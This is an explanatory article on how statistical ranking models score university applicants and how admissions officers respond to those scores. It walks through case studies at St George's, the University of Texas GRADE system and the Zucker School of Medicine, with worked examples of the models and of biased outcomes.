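# Algorithmic ranking of university applicants in the US and EU, and its influence on admissions officers

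## How universities select applicants and where a ranking model enters

Algorithmic ranking of university applicants uses a statistical model or another kind of AI system to score each applicant, so that an admissions office can put applicants in order. Universities in the United States and Europe that use such scores usually promise that people still make the final decision. How far that is true depends on how admissions officers use the score. An admissions officer here is anyone who reads applications and decides or recommends who gets in, including a professor on a graduate committee. An officer may study the file and give the score little weight, or may follow the score and skim the file, and both approaches can produce much the same list of successful applicants.

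### Reading files and sorting grades

Selective American universities mostly practise holistic review, in which officers weigh grades, essays, recommendations and the applicant's circumstances without a fixed formula. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of research on bias, the officer combines information from several pages into one overall evaluation. Officers consider more than academic merit because they are also building a class that has to meet several, often competing, institutional goals (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). Two competent officers can therefore disagree about the same file, and there is no correct answer against which to check their decisions.

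Reading applications is slow work. UCLA had more than 145,000 first-year applicants in the admissions cycle described in the Los Angeles Times article *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews*. Two people evaluate each applicant, and UCLA has somewhat more than 300 readers, so each would complete over 900 evaluations if they split the files evenly. Applicant numbers have been rising at selective colleges generally. Many of these colleges also went test-optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, letting applicants leave out their SAT or ACT scores, so officers lost a figure they had long relied on. In *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, Jinsook Lee, Emma Harvey and colleagues (2024) say these two pressures led colleges to explore machine learning, often to rank applicants so that human reviewers can concentrate on the "top" ones.

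In much of Europe, universities select applicants largely by school grades. When a programme has more applicants than places, a central agency or the university ranks them by school-leaving average and admits them from the top until the places are full. The average of the last person admitted becomes that year's cut-off. Some selective programmes instead have staff assess files, for all their places or for a reserved share. Denmark reserves a share of places for this kind of assessment, and in France many programmes on the national platform Parcoursup rank their own applicants with the help of software.

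A computer can rank applicants by grades without predicting anything. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) calls this kind of tool a score-based ranker. The admissions officer supplies a formula, such as grades plus two test scores with equal weight, and the tool sorts the applicants by the result. Anyone who knows the formula can check the order by hand. Other rankers derive their rule from data on earlier applicants, so the officer may have no formula to inspect.

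### The parts of a ranking model

From here on, "ranking model" means a statistical model of this data-driven kind. Its inputs are whatever the university has on record about an applicant before the decision. These can be academic, such as grades and test scores; demographic, such as family income or where the applicant lives; or behavioural, meaning records of the applicant's dealings with the university. New America's *The Automation of Admissions* lists a typical mixture of SAT and ACT scores, grades, zip code, and whether the student has taken a campus tour.

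The target is the outcome a model is trained to predict. Nobody can train a model to predict "promise" or "fit" directly, because the training data must contain an outcome for each earlier applicant. The review *Proactive and reactive engagement of artificial intelligence methods for education* describes models with different targets. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used past admission decisions. Another group used students' later performance in their programme. Others have predicted enrolment, because universities care about yield, the share of admitted applicants who enrol.

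From the inputs the model computes a probability that the target outcome will occur. One of the simplest ways to do this is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results into a sum $z$, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

An invented example shows how much a ranking depends on what the model is trained to predict. Anna, Ben and Clara apply to the same state university. Model A predicts whether officers in past years would have admitted an applicant. It uses only grades $g$ on a ten-point scale, with $z = g - 9$. Model B predicts whether the applicant will enrol after an offer. It uses grades, whether the applicant lives in the state ($s$) and whether they have visited the campus ($v$), with $z = 3 - 0.5g + s + v$, where $s$ and $v$ are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Grades have a negative weight in model B because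 applicants with high grades tend to get offers from other universities.

| Applicant | Grades | Lives in state | Visited campus | Model A: past admission | Model B: will enrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9.5 | no | no | 62% | 15% |
| Ben | 8.5 | yes | no | 38% | 44% |
| Clara | 7.5 | yes | yes | 18% | 78% |

Model A ranks Anna first and Clara last, and model B does the reverse, although their files have not changed. Both models could be accurate. An officer who takes Clara's high score as a sign of academic strength has misread it. Brookings' *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education* recommends that colleges keep the predicted likelihood of enrolling out of the admissions process altogether.

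Zehlike and colleagues make the same point with eight fictional applicants, each with school grades and two test scores on a scale from 1 to 5. A student with marks of 4, 5 and 5 ranks first when the marks are simply added up. The student's essay showed a strong interest in computer science, and a model that predicts success in humanities majors ranks the student tied for last. Another applicant, with marks of 2, 2 and 3, ranks sixth on the sum, last on a model for science and mathematics majors, and first on the humanities model. The fictional university interviews only the top four, so the choice of which outcome to predict determines who gets an interview before any officer has formed a view.

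Officers often don't see an applicant's predicted probability or exact rank. At the university that Hansol Lee and colleagues studied for their 2026 paper, the software converts probabilities into scores from 1 to 10, each covering a tenth of the applicant pool, with 10 for the highest probabilities. This conversion hides how far apart applicants' probabilities are. At a university that admits few of its applicants, most predicted probabilities are small, so people with a 3% and a 4% chance may get different scores while people with a 50% and a 95% chance both get a 10. Scores also depend on who else applies, so the same file can get an 8 one year and a 7 the next because the other applicants were stronger. Zehlike and colleagues single out this dependence on other applicants as the difference between ranking and ordinary classification.

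### Four ways a score can act

An admissions office can use a score to remove applicants by setting a threshold and not reading the files below it properly, or at all. Jarke and Breiter (2019), in *The datafication of education*, relay an account by Jones and McCoy of US universities that used predictive analytics to identify applicants unlikely to succeed and dismissed their applications to improve the retention figures used in accreditation and rankings. In such a system, people choose the target and the threshold, but admissions officers have no chance to question the result for a particular applicant because they never see the file.

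A score can also set the order in which officers read applications. They may still read every file, but they start with the highest-ranked. Order matters most when places or interview slots run out along the way, and it may matter even when they don't, because officers' attention fades. Researchers who evaluate rankings account for this by giving lower places less weight. One common formula divides the value of the candidate in place $i$ by $\log_2(i+1)$, which gives second place 63% of the weight of first and fourth place 43%. Zehlike and colleagues explain the discount by the greater attention that people pay to items near the top of a list. Researchers choose how steep to make the discount for each case, and these percentages don't come from watching admissions officers.

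In a third arrangement, the model's score is one of two ratings. Virginia Tech used to have two people score each short essay. Now one person and an AI model each score it, and another person steps in if the scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. Smaller gaps, and gaps of exactly two points, get no further review, so how often a person checks the model's score depends on how often the first reader's score happens to fall outside that range.

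Finally, the office can show the score beside the file without any rule for using it. Lee and colleagues describe this arrangement at their university, where officers see the applicant's decile with the application materials. No score automatically advances or eliminates anyone, and the officers weigh essays, letters and institutional priorities that the model leaves out. The promise that people make the decisions is most plausible under this arrangement, but also hardest to check. The categories can overlap. The same university let reviewers use the deciles to choose which applications to read earlier, so the score could affect both the order of reading and the judgment that followed.

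### How people respond to a machine's number

One of the ways an officer can misuse a score is what psychologists and computer scientists call automation bias, which means following a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Suppose a data-entry error has turned an applicant's top mark in mathematics into a fail and lowered the applicant's decile to 3. An officer who has the correct transcript open and still treats the applicant as a 3 shows automation bias.

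Anchoring occurs when a number seen earlier shifts a later judgment. It can happen even if the officer doesn't trust the number or think about it. An officer who would have given an essay 6 out of 10 might give it 7 after glimpsing a decile of 9, and might sincerely say they ignored the decile. Timing matters here in a way it doesn't for automation bias, because a score that appears only after the officer has recorded a rating cannot have anchored that rating.

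Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people give a model's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it make a mistake. Lee and colleagues note that people do this even when the model outperforms the human alternative. In other experiments, laypeople gave advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a person. The same person might do both. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), users tend to under-use automated recommendations and at times rely on them too much, without adequately correcting errors. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

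In other professions, risk scores influence decisions, but people also override them, sometimes for the worse. Among the field studies that Lee and colleagues review, child welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow a risk score when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to felony defendants with higher risk scores, but they were lenient with young defendants whose scores were high, and they used the scores less over time. In Kentucky, judges departed from a default recommendation based on risk scores, and did so more often to the disadvantage of Black defendants than of comparable white defendants.

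Automation bias and algorithm aversion are hard to apply to admissions because both require a standard of correctness. Automation bias presupposes that the machine is wrong, and algorithm aversion presupposes that it is accurate. In a hotline case or a bail decision, researchers can compare the score with a later outcome. A holistic decision about who belongs in a class has no such standard, except in plain factual matters like the mistyped grade. Lee and colleagues therefore ask a narrower question, whether a higher score for the same person makes a favourable decision more likely, and leave aside whether the officer or the model is right.

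### Why agreement does not show influence

If a model is built to predict past admission, officers may admit most applicants with high scores and few with low ones without being influenced by the model. The builders fitted it to officers' own decisions, so if it works at all, its scores will match the decisions of officers who have never seen them. Comparing scores with decisions therefore can't establish whether an office is independent of such a model.

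Agreement between a model's scores and admissions decisions doesn't show that the scores influenced the decisions. Suppose an admissions office has 10,000 applicants and 1,000 places to offer. A model built on earlier years sorts the applicants into deciles, which the officers don't see, and 700 of the 1,000 offers go to people in the top decile. The next year the officers do see the deciles, and again 700 offers go to the top decile. Agreement is equally high in both years, even though the scores had no influence in the first. The university also couldn't cite the 300 top-decile applicants its officers turned down in the second year as proof of their independence, because they turned down the same number without seeing the deciles.

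Suppose instead that the figure rises from 700 to 760 once officers can see the deciles. That would be only weak evidence that the deciles influenced them, because other things also change from one year to the next. The university in the study by Lee and colleagues introduced its scores just after test-optional policies had spread, while applications were increasing and officers had less time per file. Any shift in its decisions could have come from the scores, the missing test results or the shorter reading time. Retraining complicates the comparison further, because if officers rely on the score, their decisions become training data for the next version of the model, which will then agree with them even more. Zehlike and colleagues mention the danger of such a self-fulfilling prophecy.

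To distinguish influence from agreement, researchers need to vary the score while keeping the applicant the same. They can do this with fictional files, but then nobody's place is at stake. Deliberately showing officers worse scores would harm real applicants, and Lee and colleagues consider that design ethically impermissible. Instead, in a field experiment with 19,545 applications, they built two similarly accurate models and randomly chose which model's score an officer saw. Asking officers how they use the score is much cheaper and can reveal office routines that no experiment detects, but officers may not realize that the score has anchored their judgment.

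### The worry that the number displaces judgment

Well before anyone ran such a test, critics of data use in education had reasons to expect that officers would act on the score instead of the applicant's profile. One reason comes from the sociology of measurement. In their 2019 article *Objectivity as standardization in data-scientific education policy, technology and governance*, Williamson and Piattoeva use the measurement of schoolchildren's social and emotional skills to trace how measurements come to count as objective, a process they call "objectivity-making". Experts first give a disputed idea standardised definitions that make it countable. Companies and researchers then build technologies to measure it by those definitions, and policymakers treat the resulting data as objective knowledge. Jarke and Breiter, who edited the journal issue containing the article, quote its conclusion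 that this process "closes down room for subjective personal judgment".

Williamson and Piattoeva's work offers a fairly close analogy to admissions, though they did not observe admissions officers. Past officers made contestable judgments about applicants. A model builder codes those judgments as ones and zeros, the model turns them into probabilities, and a decile appears on a screen as though it were a property of the applicant, like a date of birth. The decile does not show where the original officers disagreed about similar applicants. A newly hired reader with many files to finish may find it hard to weigh one impression of an essay against a number that seems to reflect the whole office's experience.

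*The Automatic University* (2020), Williamson's review for the University and College Union, which represents academic staff in the United Kingdom, briefly discusses systems that sort applications automatically. Williamson writes that such systems might identify promising students and widen access, or might entrench disadvantage by screening out whole social groups at highly competitive institutions. More generally, the review argues that data systems move control over judgment from educators to analysts, administrators and vendors. Its argument is about what could happen, and it includes no observations of admissions officers working with a score.

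Scores may also move judgment elsewhere rather than simply replace it. Lee and colleagues cite ethnographic work by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where staff resisted algorithmic tools and the tools, once adopted, tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation. In an admissions office, discretion might move to the meeting where someone chooses the model's target, or to the decision about which deciles get a second reader. If so, watching officers read files would miss part of the effect.

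### How many offices use such tools

Lee and colleagues, citing industry surveys, report that roughly half of higher-education admissions offices were already using AI tools by 2023. This figure is a poor guide to how many offices rank applicants with AI, because the term "AI tools" covers many other uses. The Los Angeles Times article describes Georgia Tech using AI to review transfer students' transcripts, a California community college using it to spot fraudulent applications, and Caltech having an automated voice question about 10% of its recent early applicants on their research projects, with people reviewing the recordings. All three schools could report using AI in admissions, but none of these tools, as described, ranks applicants.

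Some surveys cover opinions about AI in admissions rather than its use. Acuity Insights, a company that sells admissions assessments and analytics, surveyed 160 admissions leaders in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia for a report published in 2025. EdScoop reported that just over half of them believed AI would transform the evaluation of applicants, while eCampus News (2025) reported that more than half believed it would "impact admissions". Those are rather different beliefs, and neither shows how many offices use a model. The sample would be small even for measuring use, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. *The Algorithm at the Gate* (Gooch and Haviland, 2026) draws on a February 2025 survey of graduate admissions professionals about which uses of AI they find acceptable.

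*Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) has a better design. The College Board sent its survey to about 2,800 institutions in July 2025, with questions about both the review process and AI in a single admissions cycle, 2024–25. The results still depend on admissions offices describing their own practice, and there is reason to expect that some will hold back. An administrator at Virginia Tech told the Los Angeles Times that colleagues elsewhere were interested in the university's essay-scoring tool but wary of a backlash, and were waiting to see how people reacted.

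Ruby Bhattacharya, who chairs the admission practices committee of the National Association for College Admission Counseling, told the same newspaper that the prevalence of AI in admissions is difficult to gauge because it is so new. Some large universities use only human readers to evaluate applications, including the University of California campuses and the University of Southern California, which had 83,500 applicants in its last undergraduate cycle. There is no reliable count of the ranking models in use in the US or the EU, and outsiders can examine them in detail mostly where a university has published its method or given researchers access.

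## Programs trained to copy past selectors: St George's, Texas and Zucker

Admissions staff have several times built programs to reproduce their own earlier choices. St George's Hospital Medical School in London did so around 1980, when Britain belonged to the European Community. The computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin used one on its PhD applicants from 2013 until 2020, and the Zucker School of Medicine in New York tested one on its 2020–21 applicants. These designs save time by reducing how many files people read or how closely they read them, so a score can change who gets in even if it never changes an officer's mind.

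### St George's Hospital Medical School

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program in the 1970s to do the first reading of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so most rejections came at the first reading. Franglen wanted to save work and hoped a program would remove inconsistencies between assessors.

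Franglen studied how the assessors made their choices, wrote rules to match, and kept adjusting them. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), published in the British Medical Journal, reported that by 1979 the program's gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. Both the program and the assessors graded applicants that year, and by 1982 the program did all the initial selection. IEEE Spectrum describes the same figure as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed, which is not the same as a correlation. A 90–95% share would be less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the panel about 75% of the time.

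The national application form did not ask about race. The program classified applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their surname and place of birth, and adjusted the score accordingly. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated breaches of Britain's Race Relations Act, later found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and that women lost three points on average.

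Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the program's effect on a single applicant in November 1986. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) describes asking a junior administrator, William Evans, who was entering an application, to change the answers about sex and ethnicity. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman. Lower scores were better, and Evans explained that the man would get an interview and the woman would be rejected. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the Commission's 15 and 3, although points are added in Collier's account and deducted in IEEE Spectrum's.

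The score took effect whether or not any assessor believed it. Lowry and Macpherson report about 2,000 applicants a year, of whom a quarter got an interview, so the program rejected roughly 1,500 people a year whose forms no assessor had weighed. Evans or a colleague still handled each form, but only to type in the answers. The score may also have influenced interviewers, because somebody wrote it by hand on the application form. Collier noticed it there while interviewing candidates and wondered what it meant. None of the published accounts describes a test of whether interviewers anchored on it.

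The school had several chances to notice the problem. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed the program before its formal adoption and saw nothing wrong; when Evans raised concerns in 1984, a line manager replied that they should stay confidential. IEEE Spectrum reports that some staff found the rules about names and birthplaces during an internal review. Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

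The make-up of the student body did not reveal the problem either. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so judged by enrolment alone the school seemed to be doing rather well. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) offers clearing as an explanation. This is the late round in which universities fill places left over once exam results are out, and 37% of the non-Caucasian students at St George's had come in through it, against 11% of the Caucasian students. Many of the non-Caucasian students had apparently got the grades and entered by a route that did not depend on the program.

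Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission, which published its findings in February 1988. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission criticised the many staff who did not know what the program contained, and those who knew but failed to report it. It recommended that everyone who takes part in selection find out what such a program contains, that no one person have sole responsibility for any stage, and that the national form include a question about racial origin to allow monitoring of the results. It did not serve the school with a formal non-discrimination notice. St George's scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had turned down. Hansard's *St George's Medical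 School* records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures.

### The trouble with past decisions as a target

Lowry and Macpherson thought it important that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". They were probably right about where the penalties came from, but a program can copy past decisions accurately and still treat people worse than the original selectors did.

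Suppose that officers in past years saw 100 white and 100 non-white applicants with identical borderline records, and invited 55 of the white applicants and 45 of the non-white applicants. A model that uses race, or a proxy for it, will correctly estimate a 55% chance of an invitation for the white applicants and 45% for the non-white applicants. If the office now invites everyone whose estimated chance is above 50%, it invites all 100 white applicants and none of the non-white applicants. This rule agrees with 110 of the 200 past decisions, and no other rule using the same information can agree with more. The most accurate rule therefore widens the gap in invitation rates from 10 percentage points to 100.

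Disagreement among human readers gives applicants some protection against this, because a person whom one prejudiced reader would mark down may get a different reader. A program applies the same penalty every time. The published figures don't show whether the St George's program widened the panel's bias in this way, because they include the harm done by the program but no comparable count for the panel before it.

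Past decisions are still attractive as training data, because every earlier applicant has one. An office that wants to predict grades or graduation has data only on the people it admitted. "We don't know how somebody would have done who you didn't admit," the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told Higher Ed Dive in 2023. A model of past decisions avoids this gap, but its data don't show whether those decisions were good. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, made a similar point to Inside Higher Ed about the Texas system. Without a correct answer to compare against, the builders can check only whether the model agrees with the committee, and a model that reproduces the committee's bias will pass that check.

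### GRADE at the University of Texas at Austin

In the early 1990s the Texas computer science department received about 200 PhD applications a year and gave each at least two full reviews. Two decades later the pool had nearly tripled, and the same procedure would have taken about 1,400 reviews and 700 hours of faculty time. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes the department's response, a model called the Graduate Admissions Evaluator that estimates how likely the committee is to admit each applicant.

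GRADE uses logistic regression, and training looks for the input weights $w$ that make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w^\top x_i}\right) + \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j|$$

Here $x_i$ holds the inputs for past applicant $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the committee admitted that person and −1 if it rejected them. The first sum grows when the model gives a low probability to the committee's actual decision. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ for every unit of weight on any input.

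This penalty is why the model keeps so few inputs. If $\lambda = 2$ and giving an input a weight of 0.1 improves the first sum by only 0.15, the penalty of 0.2 outweighs the improvement, so the best weight is exactly zero. Another common penalty, based on the square of the weight, would add just 0.02, and the input would stay in. GRADE had 427 inputs after encoding and gave 58 of them a non-zero weight. Waters and Miikkulainen preferred this method partly because a person can read through 58 weights and see whether they make sense before anyone uses the model.

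The inputs included grades, scores on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), research area, preferred advisor and the applicant's previous universities. Faculty had sorted universities into "elite", "good" and "other". The model also used each university's own record with the committee. If the committee had admitted $n^+$ of its past applicants and rejected $n^-$, the estimated admission rate was

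$$\frac{\alpha + n^+}{\alpha + \beta + n^+ + n^-}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ keep the estimate sensible for places with few applicants. With invented values of 1 and 9, an unknown university starts at 10%. One with ten past applicants, all rejected, falls to 5%, and one with five out of ten admitted rises to 30%. GRADE used the estimate in the form of log odds, and it was one of the most heavily weighted inputs. The committee's old opinion of a university thus counted for or against every new applicant from there.

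The software reduced the text of recommendation letters to 50 numerical features. Words such as "best", "research" and "PhD" pointed towards admission, and "good", "class" and "programming" towards rejection. The builders left out the statement of purpose because it did not improve the predictions. They had no reliable way to extract publications, awards, the applicant's undergraduate subject or the standing of the letter writers, so they told reviewers to look for these themselves.

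Reviewers saw the result as a score out of 5, the scale they used for their own ratings, along with the applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes. To measure the strength of an applicant's grade average, for example, the software replaced it with each other applicant's average in turn and compared the resulting probabilities with the original. If an applicant's chance was 30% with their own grades and 18% on average with other people's, grades counted as a strength of 12 percentage points.

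#### A score that nobody saw

In 2012 the department ran GRADE alongside its normal process and hid the scores from the committee, so they could not have anchored or persuaded anyone. The scores still affected the process, because each file first got one full review instead of two, and went no further if both the reviewer and GRADE favoured rejection. This reduced the number of reviews the department needed by 24%.

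Previously, an applicant who drew a harsh first reader would routinely have had a second. In 2012, that depended on a GRADE score that neither reader saw. A second reading was worthwhile because two people's scores for the same file fell within 0.2 of each other only about half the time. Waters and Miikkulainen correctly say that the final decisions rested on human scores alone, but GRADE had helped determine how many human scores each file received.

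#### Full reviews and brief checks

For 2013 the department trained GRADE on 1,467 applications from the previous four years and showed its scores to the nine committee members. The score now determined how much work each of the 588 new applications required.

| GRADE score | Likely result | Files | Required of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | Admit | 27 | Brief check |
| Above 3.83, up to 4.4 | Uncertain | 148 | Full review |
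| 3.83 or below | Reject | 413 | Brief check |

In a brief check, the reviewer looked for information the model lacked, such as publications, awards or an unusual home institution. Reviewers had to carry out a full review and enter a score only if they disagreed with GRADE. The committee then sorted the files again, using GRADE's score where there was no human one, and sent 103 for a second round. These were files near the line between admission and rejection, plus some further away on which a reviewer had differed from GRADE by more than 0.2. The whole committee met to make the final decisions.

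A full review took about 20 minutes on average, and a check took about four. The committee estimated that GRADE's ordering and comments had made full reviews 25% quicker, so they must have taken around 27 minutes before. An applicant in the bottom band could therefore go from two full reviews, which took about 53 minutes of faculty time, to a four-minute check by one person. That person could see GRADE's score and its list of weaknesses, and knew that disagreeing would take about 15 more minutes, so even a reviewer with no particular faith in the model had a reason to let the score stand.

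This could hurt an applicant with middling grades and a brilliant research proposal. The published list of things to look for in a check does not mention the statement of purpose, and the model did not point reviewers to it either, so the applicant might depend on a reviewer choosing to open it. GRADE did use letters of recommendation, and reviewers could open the whole file, although four minutes gave them little time to read it. Yasmeen Musthafa, a physics PhD student who criticised GRADE publicly, therefore overstated the problem in telling Inside Higher Ed that it threw out personal statements and letters "completely".

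#### Savings and disagreements

The department carried out 1,125 reviews for 545 files in 2011. In 2013 it needed 362 full reviews for 588 files, which Waters and Miikkulainen report as a 71% reduction per applicant. They put the total time at 145 hours, compared with about 549 under the old procedure, a saving of 74%. Both percentages leave out 150 extra reviews by committee members who did not follow the chair's instructions. If those were all full reviews, the reduction was about 58% in reviews and 64% in hours. Waters and Miikkulainen call the extra reviews unnecessary because they did not affect the outcome. They do not explain why the members did them, but some professors may not have wanted a score to decide how closely they read.

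The paper does not report how often reviewers overruled GRADE. GRADE placed 440 files in the two bands meant for a brief check, and 362 files got only that. The other 78, or 18%, received further review. Not all of those were disagreements, because reviewers also passed on files from their own students or from outside their expertise, and the 78 may include some of the 150 extra reviews. The true rate of overruling in these two bands was probably below 18%.

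Waters and Miikkulainen also report that GRADE came within 0.2 of the human score on 40% of files, while two human reviewers came that close to each other on 50.3%. The 40% can only refer to files that a person scored separately, because the 362 silent agreements alone would make up 62% of the pool. Where GRADE and the reviewers differed, GRADE's score tended to be too low. The largest gaps were on files that GRADE scored between 1 and 2 and people scored between 2 and 4, so some reviewers clearly noticed strengths the model had missed, though many of those applicants were still rejected.

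GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions correctly in 2013. The committee admitted only 92 of the 588 applicants, so predicting rejection for everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. GRADE did better as a filter for weak files, and could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes. But the 2013 committee had seen GRADE's scores and read most of the low-scoring files only briefly, so it is unknown what it would have decided after two full reviews of each file.

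#### Gender, race and the end of GRADE

GRADE's builders included gender, ethnicity and national origin among the model's inputs, and the model gave all three zero weight. Waters and Miikkulainen concluded that the department admitted people on academic merit. The zero weights are not enough to show this, because the L1 penalty sets an input's weight to zero when other inputs provide most of the same information. Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed named likely sources of that information, including women's colleges, historically Black universities and the gendered wording of recommendation letters. The zero weights do distinguish GRADE from the St George's program, whose rules included a penalty for a foreign name. Manish Raghavan, then a PhD candidate at Cornell University who studied bias in algorithms, was surprised that nobody seemed to have audited how GRADE's scores differed between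 groups.

The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, according to Texas Standard's *UT quietly ends use of algorithm to evaluate computer science PhD applicants*. Few people outside the department had heard of the system until that December, when its two creators presented it to Maryland's physics department and the talk drew criticism on Twitter. The Texas department tweeted in reply that it no longer used GRADE, and did so during the talk, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that changes in the data and software had made GRADE too difficult to maintain, and that at least one faculty member had evaluated applicants at each stage.

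Rolston was not reassured, saying that telling a reader the algorithm is against an applicant "will inevitably bias the way you look at it". GRADE's records cannot show whether the scores had this anchoring effect, because in 2013 no reviewers read a comparable set of files without them. Rolston also objected that the model had preserved whatever bias the committee had in 2013. But the builders had expected to add each year's new decisions to the training data, which would have kept the model up to date but trained it on decisions that GRADE had already helped to shape.

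### The Zucker School of Medicine

Zucker receives over 5,000 applications a year for a class of about 100, and interviews 700 to 800 people. In *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening*, Keir, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to predict who would get an interview. They had five years of records on 27,841 applicants, and kept 22,258 after dropping those with no recorded interview decision and a few with incomplete data. They trained a model on 60% of these, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%.

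The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their score on the Medical College Admission Test is above a certain value. The software builds one small tree, measures where its predictions differ from the recorded decisions, then builds another to correct part of the error. It repeats this process and adds the trees' outputs together. The model can give research experience more weight at one level of grades than at another without anyone specifying that combination, whereas GRADE's builders had to define such combinations by hand.

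The 20 inputs included grades, test scores, hours of volunteering and research, publications, military service and the date of submission. They excluded names and birthplaces to keep the model from learning to penalise them. They included race, as three indicators for African American, Latino and Native American applicants, because the school wanted a diverse class, and being Latino raised an applicant's predicted chance. Another of the most important inputs was a connection to the institution, such as a relative working for the hospital system. The model's use of its inputs resembles the committee's rubric and habits, including any preference for well-connected applicants, though Keir and colleagues see it as evidence that the model decides "for the right reasons".

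On the test set the model had an AUROC of 0.93, so it would score a random invited applicant above a random rejected one 93% of the time. Its accuracy was 88%. It identified 74% of the applicants the committee had invited, and 63% of all the applicants it selected had been invited. These numbers imply that the committee had invited about 17% of the test set, so a program that invited nobody would have been about 83% accurate. Keir and colleagues don't regard 100% accuracy as the goal. In one season, applicants whose evaluator scores totaled between 30 and 40 had about an even chance of an interview, and a model that reproduced each of those decisions would have learned the committee's inconsistencies along with its standards.

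#### Screening by confidence bands

The researchers then simulated a full cycle with the 6,092 applicants of 2020–21. They set two thresholds on the model's prediction, rejecting applicants below the lower one and inviting those above the upper one to interview. This settled 4,403 cases, with 3,991 rejections and 412 invitations. The other 1,689 applicants, whose predictions were too uncertain, went to human evaluators, who issued 583 invitations.

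Keir and colleagues report 96% accuracy for the combined process. They measure accuracy against the committee's actual interview decisions, and they describe no second, independent reading of the 1,689 deferred files. The human decisions on those files therefore appear to have been compared with themselves and automatically counted as correct. If so, all the errors must be in the files that were not deferred. The paper also reports that 90% of the combined process's invitations matched the committee's, and that the process found 85% of the people the committee invited.

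| Who decided | Applicants | Invited | Invited, but not by the committee | Rejected | Rejected, but invited by the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4,403 | 412 | about 100 | 3,991 | about 158 |
| Human evaluator | 1,689 | 583 | 0 by construction | 1,106 | 0 by construction |

The model's own accuracy comes out at about 94%, on a group in which rejecting everyone would have been right 89% of the time. Nearly a quarter of its invitations went to people the committee had not invited. Its rejections were more reliable, with about 4% wrong, but those 158 people were 15% of everyone the committee had chosen to interview. In live use under this design they would have lost their interview without a human reading their file. (The paper's demographic table lists 1,582 applicants as invited, which fits neither the 995 invitations in the simulation nor the 85%.)

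A human who reads only the deferred files cannot catch these mistakes. The thresholds depend on the model's confidence, which is high when an applicant's recorded data resemble those of people the committee used to reject. The inputs excluded letters and personal statements because they were hard to extract and anonymise, although they play a considerable role in the committee's own rubric. Strong letters therefore cannot move an applicant from the "reject" band into the pile that somebody reads. Keir and colleagues point out that the school would still read the complete application of everyone who came to an interview, but this does not help applicants who are not invited to one.

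As an exception, they recommend that a person should read the files of all Native American applicants, because there were only 36 in the pool and the model rejected them at a higher rate than others. They also acknowledge that making decisions more uniform does not remove systemic bias and might make it worse.

### Later use of such screening

The Zucker simulation affected no real applicants, but the school has since begun using a similar system. *AI will now read your medical school application*, a January 2025 article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), reports that an AI system at Zucker reads every application first and sorts it into "yes", "further review" or a group that falls short of the baseline criteria. Committee members read the first two groups. Rona Woldenberg, the associate dean for admissions and a co-author of the simulation study, said this had reduced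 the pool from 5,000 to between 1,500 and 2,000.

Unlike in the simulation, people now read the files the model favours as well as the doubtful ones. That deals with the model's weakness in choosing whom to invite, but the committee still doesn't read the files of 3,000 or more applicants a year. Admissions leaders told AAMC that the tools produce recommendations, which staff review to confirm that applicants meet the criteria. For the lowest group, that review could be anything from a proper look at the file to a glance at a list. On its *Selection Criteria* page, the Zucker School of Medicine promises that the committee evaluates each application through "a comprehensive, individualized review", and also discloses that AI supports decision-making during admission.

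The NYU Grossman School of Medicine also trained a system on past applications, using more than 14,000 from 2013 to 2017. The school ran the system for a cycle without letting it affect decisions, found that it repeatedly matched the human recommendations, and then adopted it for initial screening. St George's had tested its program in much the same way in 1979.

Companies also sell such programs. Student Select, which had contracts with about a dozen universities in 2023, uses a university's rubric and past decisions to sort applicants into three tiers by likelihood of admission. Its chief technology officer told Higher Ed Dive that officers can approve the top tier more quickly, while staff still review everyone else.

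## Enrolment scores built on applicants' behaviour

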